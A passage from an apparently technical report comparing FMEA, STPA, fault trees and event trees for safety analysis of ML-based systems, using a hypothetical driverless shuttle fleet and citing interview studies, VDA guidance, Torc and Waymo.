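Rismani and colleagues asked people who manage the social and ethical risks of ML systems for their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. Between June and August 2022, they interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies: 11 researchers, nine analysts and advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique, alternating which came first. The interviewees then described how they might apply each method to an ML system they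 had already assessed.

They strongly agreed that either method would add useful structure to their work, in which they lacked clear guidance and common definitions. Their reservations differed:

| Topic | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Many knew similar processes | Parts of it were new, and people wanted evidence that it worked |
| People who use or are affected by the system | No systematic way to consider how people interact with the model | Starts from stakeholders and losses, which many liked |
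| The model itself | Hard to divide a large model into functions | Hard to draw a control structure for a model |
| Limits | Could name failure modes but doubted they could name them all | Feedback loops may oversimplify social effects, and it is hard to know where to stop |

The third row matters most for ML components. FMEA needs parts with functions and STPA needs controllers with commands, and a large model contains neither. One research scientist said of its functions that "the boundaries are not there anymore". Analysts can avoid this by treating the whole model as one part or one controller, as in the shuttle's worksheet and control diagram, and relying on tests to find which inputs it gets wrong.

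Several interviewees also worried about applying either method to models with no fixed purpose, such as large language models. An analyst can trace a missed pedestrian to a collision because the shuttle has a known job on known roads, but the effect of a wrong sentence from a general-purpose model depends on who reads it and why.

Some of the doubts were about company incentives more than the methods. Interviewees said that firms reward teams for launching products and that risk assessment can delay a launch. One product manager thought engineering teams could not adopt such processes unless their incentives changed dramatically. A team under pressure to launch might well choose FMEA because it is familiar, even if STPA would suit the system better.

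Nobody in this study carried out an analysis, so it provides no evidence about which method finds more problems. The interviewees were thinking mainly about unfairness and other social harms, and their views may not apply to collisions. Rismani and colleagues mention an earlier study by Martelaro and others, who concluded from eight interviews that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support ML systems. Both studies collected opinions, so their somewhat different conclusions may reflect whom the researchers interviewed.

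### Hazards found and accidents prevented

All of the counts give every hazard equal weight, but hazards differ greatly in how often they cause harm. Suppose one method finds 20 hazards that would each cause an accident once every ten million kilometres, and another finds two that would each cause one every 100,000 kilometres. Fixing the first set would prevent two accidents per million kilometres, and fixing the second would prevent 20. A study that counted hazards would wrongly rank the first method higher.

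Researchers could test the methods more directly against real accidents by using products whose later incidents are known. They could give several teams a product's design documents from before its release, have half the teams use FMEA and half use STPA, and check which later incidents each team anticipated. The Google pilot that Mylius cites came close to this because the engineers related the defects they found to real incidents. A fair comparison would need teams who had not heard about the incidents, which would rule out a case as well known as the Cruise crash. It would also need enough teams to distinguish the effect of the method from differences between analysts.

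Learned components remain almost untested in these comparisons. The car in Sulaman's study had a camera and a radar, but the researchers deliberately assumed a simple object detection system. Both analysts recorded that it might fail or give a wrong result, and neither had to consider which people or vehicles it would overlook. The train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft warnings in the Stuttgart experiment came from a time when such systems followed programmed rules. In 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and functional resonance analysis to an AI coding agent, but did not test FMEA.

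A comparison of FMEA with another method on the shuttle's camera detector might well find no difference, because both teams would need the same test drives to learn that the detector misses people in low sun.

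## The case for keeping FMEA and ways of combining it

In the published comparisons, FMEA and STPA each found hazards that the other missed, so a team that abandoned FMEA would probably miss some hazards. Defenders say it would also lose a review of every part of the system, a ranking of what to fix, a link from each failure to a test or safeguard, and a document that engineers and auditors already know how to read.

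### What defenders value in FMEA

An FMEA team works through a list of parts or functions. VDA does not consider the analysis finished until the team has evaluated every relevant function and dealt with every risk it found. VDA describes fault tree analysis as focused on individual failure paths and not comprehensive. An analyst going down the parts list will eventually reach the shuttle's door controller, which could open a door on a bend, while one who starts from collisions may never consider it.

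The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists FMEA among the basic tools of safety-critical design without arguing for it, but its findings on ML components support using it. The academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that designers must allow for their errors. FMEA helps designers do this because each worksheet row starts by supposing that a part has failed, and an ML component is certain to fail sooner or later.

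The National Academies also want developers to set a separate accuracy target for each driving scenario, with the lowest error rates where an error would do the most harm. A team can use the severity column of its FMEA as a starting point for those targets.

Ranking is the FMEA feature that other methods most often lack. According to VDA, HAZOP identifies deviations without assessing their risk, fault trees include no step for prioritising risks, and an ISO 21448 analysis has no systematic way to weight them. FMEA's scores can mislead, as when the shuttle's worksheet ranked weak brake pressure below a phantom object. But a team that can afford to fix only ten of its sixty open problems has to choose somehow, and the scores at least give it a starting point for debate.

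An FMEA form also has columns for preventing and detecting each failure, for the person responsible and for a deadline. Torc, the driverless-truck developer, built its FMEA of the ML development pipeline around these links between failures and actions. In one row, the failure is a test set derived from the training data, which can make a model look more reliable than it is, and the remedy is to collect an independent set. Other remedies are weaker. For inadequate feature engineering, meaning poor preparation of the inputs a model learns from, Torc recommends documenting every change to the data, which would help somebody trace the problem later but would not fix it.

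Torc's argument that FMEA is familiar is more convincing. Safety professionals in many industries can read an FMEA and pick out high-risk steps and gaps, and a company can submit one as evidence in a safety case. Five of the paper's six authors work at Torc, which has to persuade such reviewers that its own trucks are safe, and the sixth works at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. They leave demonstrating the method's benefits to future work, so the advantages they list are predictions.

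VDA complains that the rules of the International Automotive Task Force, which sets quality requirements for car suppliers, restrict engineers' choice of method. Some of FMEA's popularity may therefore reflect what customers demand.

Waymo (2020) described using FMEA alongside other methods. Its engineers used design FMEA and fault trees to derive hardware requirements, such as duplicate brake and steering actuators and a second computer that can stop the vehicle. They found STPA important for complex systems because it can reveal dangerous interactions that are not obvious from the components. They also developed their own hazard analysis method for driving software when existing methods did not suit it.

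Waymo concluded that "no single safety methodology is sufficiently holistic". It chose methods according to the system and its stage of development, and did not describe a single merged procedure. This account dates from October 2020, when Waymo's vehicles had driven only about 119,000 kilometres without a human driver, and the company's practice may have changed since.

### How worksheet rows fit into a fault tree

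A fault tree has one unwanted event at the top, and the analyst works down from it to the causes. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them must be present. The analyst stops at basic events, which are causes the team decides not to break down further.

The shuttle's worksheet has a row in which the planner delivers no new path in time. The safeguard is a timer that triggers a controlled stop after 0.3 seconds. The shuttle therefore keeps following an outdated path only if the planner is late and the timer also fails, which is an AND gate. Most of the row can be copied into the tree:

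| Entry in the planner's row | Column | Place in the fault tree |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle follows an outdated path | Effect | Event above the AND gate |
| No new path in time | Failure mode | One input to the AND gate |
| Computer overload in a crowded scene | Cause | Basic event below that input |
| Timer that triggers a controlled stop | Safeguard | The other input, once negated: "timer does not trigger a stop" |

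The tree makes the analyst treat the safeguard as something that can fail. Suppose the planner is late once every 1,000 hours of driving and the timer fails once every 10,000 times it is needed. If these failures are independent, the shuttle follows an outdated path once every ten million hours. The fleet drives 360,000 hours a year, so this would happen about once every 28 years.

Now suppose that the timer program runs on the planner's computer, and that one overload in a hundred delays both. The event then happens once in 100,000 hours, or between three and four times a year across the fleet. The analyst should rate this failure as much harder to detect. Raising the detection score from 2 to 8 would increase the row's total from 48 to 192 and move the planner from fifth place in the worksheet to second.

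Software has no reliable failure statistics, so the timer's failure figure would be a guess. The analyst can still see from the tree that everything depends on the timer being independent of the planner, and an engineer can check which computer the timer runs on.

Basic events need not be failures. VDA includes incorrect requirements and human errors among them, and an analyst could join "shuttle at 18 kilometres per hour", "child hidden four metres ahead" and "child steps out" with an AND gate. But none of these events would appear in a worksheet row, so the analyst would have to think of them without the worksheet.

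### FMEA with fault trees

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, includes both bottom-up and top-down analysis. VDA's guide shows how a project can put them in sequence:

1. The team carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). It rates each hazardous malfunction for severity, for exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter) and for controllability (how easily people could avoid the harm). The ratings give a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, and the team writes a safety goal for each hazard.
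2. The team carries out a design FMEA of the whole system and repeats it until safeguards cover every risk it has listed.
3. At the higher levels, B to D, the team builds a fault tree for the violation of each safety goal and analyses the software architecture for safety.
4. At every level, the team finishes with a dependent failure analysis to check that parts it treats as independent really are.

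The shuttle's team could then compare the tree and the worksheet in both directions. "Emergency brake jammed" is a basic event in the tree for a failed stop, but the worksheet has no row for the emergency brake, so the team adds one. If a row with a severity of 10 appears in no tree, either the trees are incomplete or the score is wrong.

This sequence works best for combinations of failures. It does little to address hazards that arise without a malfunction, because HARA, as VDA describes it, also begins with malfunctions. In its worked example of a lane-keeping system, VDA recommends an additional ISO 21448 analysis for construction sites, where lane markings can confuse a camera that is working normally.

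### STPA first, then FMEA on the critical parts

A team can instead let STPA decide where a detailed worksheet is worth the effort. VDA says that STPA's results can supplement an FMEA, which in turn supplies the scores that STPA lacks. One way to connect them is as follows:

1. The team carries out an STPA of the whole system, down to the loss scenarios.
2. It marks as critical every part that appears in a scenario for one of the worst hazards.
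3. It writes detailed worksheet rows for those parts. The STPA safety constraints set the standards of performance, and the hazards go into the effect column.
4. It scores the rows and chooses safeguards, tests and people responsible.
5. If a row has an effect that matches no hazard, the team corrects the hazard list and repeats the affected part of the STPA.

Taking standards from the constraints also determines how large a position error must be to count as a failure. The threshold would be the planner's 60-centimetre limit, not the average that the camera detector's developers used, so the errors on half-hidden pedestrians would count as failures and raise the occurrence score.

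The last step can catch a mistake in the STPA. A worksheet row for the door controller would list the effect "a passenger falls out on a bend", which matches none of the shuttle's three hazards because they cover only its speed, its braking and where it stops. The STPA team had listed injury to passengers as a loss but had overlooked an open door as a way for it to happen.

The team would never make that correction if it wrote rows only for the parts that STPA marked, because the door controller would not be among them. The STPA in Sulaman and colleagues' comparison missed a slow operating system for a similar reason. The team can reduce this risk by writing one coarse row for each unmarked part, covering loss of its function and activation at the wrong time. VDA also describes a quicker method, the structured what-if technique, in which a moderator asks a group questions such as what would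 happen if an interface did not work as specified. It is less systematic than FMEA and depends more on the group's experience.

RESHA, the nuclear industry's combination of STPA with fault trees, is useful where redundancy is the main safeguard, but unlike FMEA, it does not give each part its own row.

### Choosing by development phase

VDA's guide divides a product's life into four phases and rates how useful fifteen methods are in each. VDA says combining methods is often the best approach, and it expects teams to revisit earlier analyses when they learn something new in later phases. The table arranges the main methods by the information VDA says each one needs.

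| Phase | What the team examines | Methods it can use by then | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Rough architecture, boundaries, requirements, how new the design is | HARA, STPA | Decide whether the system includes the whole fleet |
| Design | Software parts, interfaces, bought-in software, safety mechanisms | FMEA, fault trees, common cause analysis, HAZOP | Find that the timer shares the planner's computer |
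| Implementation and test | Whether requirements and safeguards work in practice | Tests of scenarios from the ISO 21448 analysis | Run the detector and planner together on recorded drives |
| Maintenance | Problems in use, updates, changed conditions | DRBFM for changes, event trees | Review a new version of the camera detector |

An event tree runs in the opposite direction from a fault tree. It starts with one event and branches at each safeguard or step, depending on whether it works. VDA's example is a remote software update for a brake control unit. The update must download correctly, pass an integrity check, install and restart, and VDA assigns illustrative failure probabilities of 1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 per cent to these steps. For a fleet of 120 shuttles, the same probabilities give these averages:

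| Outcome of one update | Probability | Average number of shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Update works | 98.3% | 118 |
| Update stops safely and the old version stays | 1.1% | 1.3 |
| Installation leaves the control unit inconsistent | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| Control unit fails on restart | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The most likely problems, a bad download or a failed check, are harmless. According to VDA, engineers should strengthen diagnosis and recovery in the last two steps, where a failure could disable the brakes. However, the averages don't reflect the correlation between shuttles. All 120 receive the same file, so a mistake in it would probably affect them all at once. The company should therefore update a few shuttles first.

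The guide may still change. In January 2026, VDA's quality management centre (VDA QMC) expected the final version in the first quarter of that year, according to its schedule, *Project groups status* (2026). By March, it instead expected another draft in the second quarter of 2027.

### The shuttle in one combined workflow

The shuttle's team can combine these pieces in five steps. The order matters because each step provides something the next could not easily produce alone.

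1. **STPA of the fleet.** The team draws all 120 shuttles and the eight operators in one control diagram. It derives a speed limit beside places where a person may be hidden, and it identifies the queue for help during a power cut.
2. **Worksheet.** The team writes rows for every part and interface, with the most detail for parts that the STPA marked as critical. The row for the door controller sends it back to add a hazard.
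3. **Fault trees and common cause analysis.** The team builds a tree for each severe hazard. At every AND gate it asks whether one cause could produce both inputs, which leads it to the power converter that feeds both detectors and to the timer on the planner's computer.
4. **Measurement.** Testers replace the guesses in the worksheet with figures from recorded drives and simulation, including joint misses, the length of detection gaps and the distance between planned paths and pedestrians.
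5. **Monitoring in service.** The company compares each incident with the worksheet and reviews the affected rows whenever a model changes.

For the fourth step, the National Academies recommend a catalogue of scenarios and a separate team of testers who collect their own data. The shuttle's testers might find that the detector's overall miss rate is acceptable but that it misses too many people beside parked vans at dusk. Waymo went further and checked whether it had chosen the right scenarios. It replayed recorded drives with new software. It also let the software drive with a human supervisor and, when the supervisor took over, simulated what would have happened otherwise.

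| Kind of failure | Step that should find it first | What a later step adds | What can stay unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failed part: child behind the van | STPA, if the hazard covers people not yet detected | Worksheet row for the new speed rule; track test with a dummy | A triggering condition that nobody imagined and no drive included |
| Mismatched assumptions: woman placed 1.2 m too far away | Worksheet, using the planner's limit as the standard | Measurement shows that it affects one pedestrian in twenty | A mismatch too rare to appear in the recordings |
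| Errors over time and feedback: braking tilts the camera | STPA, under "wrong duration" | Closed-loop simulation shows how close the shuttle gets | A loop that the simulator does not reproduce |
| Correlated errors: both detectors miss a dark, wet coat | Common cause analysis, if the team searches inputs as well as wiring | Count of joint misses | A weak correlation, or a hard input missing from the data |
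| Many vehicles: queue for operators | STPA of the whole fleet | Calculation of the queue for each fleet size | Effects involving other companies' vehicles |

Of the five failures, the worksheet catches only one before the other methods do. A team that kept FMEA mainly to catch emergent failures would therefore be disappointed. FMEA is worth keeping in this workflow because it covers the doors, sensors and pumps that nobody was thinking about and records who must fix what.

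More data would shorten the last column but would not empty it. The National Academies point out that developers cannot check before deployment whether the new situations in their tests are representative of those the system will meet. Waymo was already combining methods in 2020, and its vehicles still hit the same towed pickup twice in 2023 and stopped at dark junctions in 2025. Those events do not show that the combination was poor, since nobody knows how many others it prevented.

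### Duplicated work

When a team combines methods, the same failure, such as a jammed emergency brake, could appear in an FMEA worksheet row, a fault tree and an STPA loss scenario, and someone has to write all three and update them when the design changes. VDA says the industry's existing risk analyses already tend to take too much time and labour, and it rates the effort for FMEA and fault trees as high even before a team combines them.

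Teams can avoid some of this by grouping equivalent failures. In VDA's example, the driver, passenger and side airbags have different functions but the same signal flow, so one set of failure modes can serve for all of them. The shuttle's two pressure sensors could also share rows, as long as the team checks separately for a cause that affects both.

Reusing a supplier's analysis saves more work, but the supplier's assumptions may not match the new vehicle. VDA describes a sensor that gives stable results up to 85°C, which a carmaker installs where the temperature can reach 100°C, so the supplier's analysis is wrong for the car even though it is correct for the supplier's own conditions. VDA therefore asks the customer to request a list of "assumptions of use", compare them with the new vehicle, and treat every difference as a new or modified risk. If the supplier tested the shuttle's camera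 detector on cars, with the camera 1.5 metres above the road, the team would have to ask what changes when it mounts the camera at 2.5 metres.

This comparison might take a few days, much less than a new analysis. It also gives the team a reason to ask for information that developers of ML components often do not volunteer. The supplier may refuse, citing confidentiality, which VDA lists among the obstacles to sharing analyses. The team would then have to run its own tests on the detector.

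### Incompatible vocabularies

Analysts who use different methods can misunderstand one another without noticing. When an FMEA analyst and an STPA analyst discuss "late braking", they may mean different things, because only the FMEA analyst measures lateness against the planner's own deadline.

VDA's 2025 guide is meant to reduce confusion, but it is inconsistent in several places. Its procedure uses DFA for dependent failure analysis, but its closing list of methods expands the abbreviation as design failure analysis or design for assembly. It introduces CPA as a criticality and prioritisation analysis, then repeatedly calls it critical path analysis, a scheduling technique that the list rates as unsuitable for software risks. It also describes event trees as bottom-up in one place and deductive in another. These errors would be easy to correct, but an engineer could lose time by looking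 up the wrong CPA.

The shuttle's team can limit the damage by keeping a single numbered list of hazards across all methods. The worksheet's effect column, the fault trees' top events and the unsafe control actions would all refer to that list. Analysts would then need to agree only on what they were trying to prevent, and could otherwise keep their own vocabulary. However, a hazard missing from the list is easier to miss in every method at once, which makes the door controller's row more valuable.

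### Unearned confidence

A worksheet looks reassuring when every cell is filled and every action is assigned. Torc suggests using its template as a checklist to ensure that a team has missed no critical step in the ML pipeline, but a checklist can reveal a skipped step only if that step is on the list. Torc also claims that its method can address "many if not all" of the activities that the main standards for autonomous vehicles require or recommend. A manager could easily mistake this for a claim about the truck's safety, although the method examines only how developers build the models.

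Combining methods could add to false confidence. If the same five engineers produce an STPA, an FMEA worksheet and a set of fault trees, the three will probably agree, and a reviewer may take that as confirmation. The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers at two universities made the same mistakes without any contact. Disagreements between teams are therefore a better guide to what needs work than agreement.

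Defenders reply that the reader is at fault, and Torc does say that its FMEA belongs in a wider safety case. The reply is fair but not sufficient, because an FMEA form has no space for what the team did not consider. The shuttle's team could add a page listing the conditions it left out, such as snow, and the assumptions it could not check, such as the origin of a supplier's training data.

The company can also test the worksheet against experience. Suppose the shuttles have 30 incidents and near misses in their first six months, and the worksheet has rows for 24 of them. The team should investigate the other six first, even if they were mild, because the analysts may have missed more serious failures for the same reason. If all six involved interactions between shuttles and other road users, adding rows for individual parts is unlikely to help.
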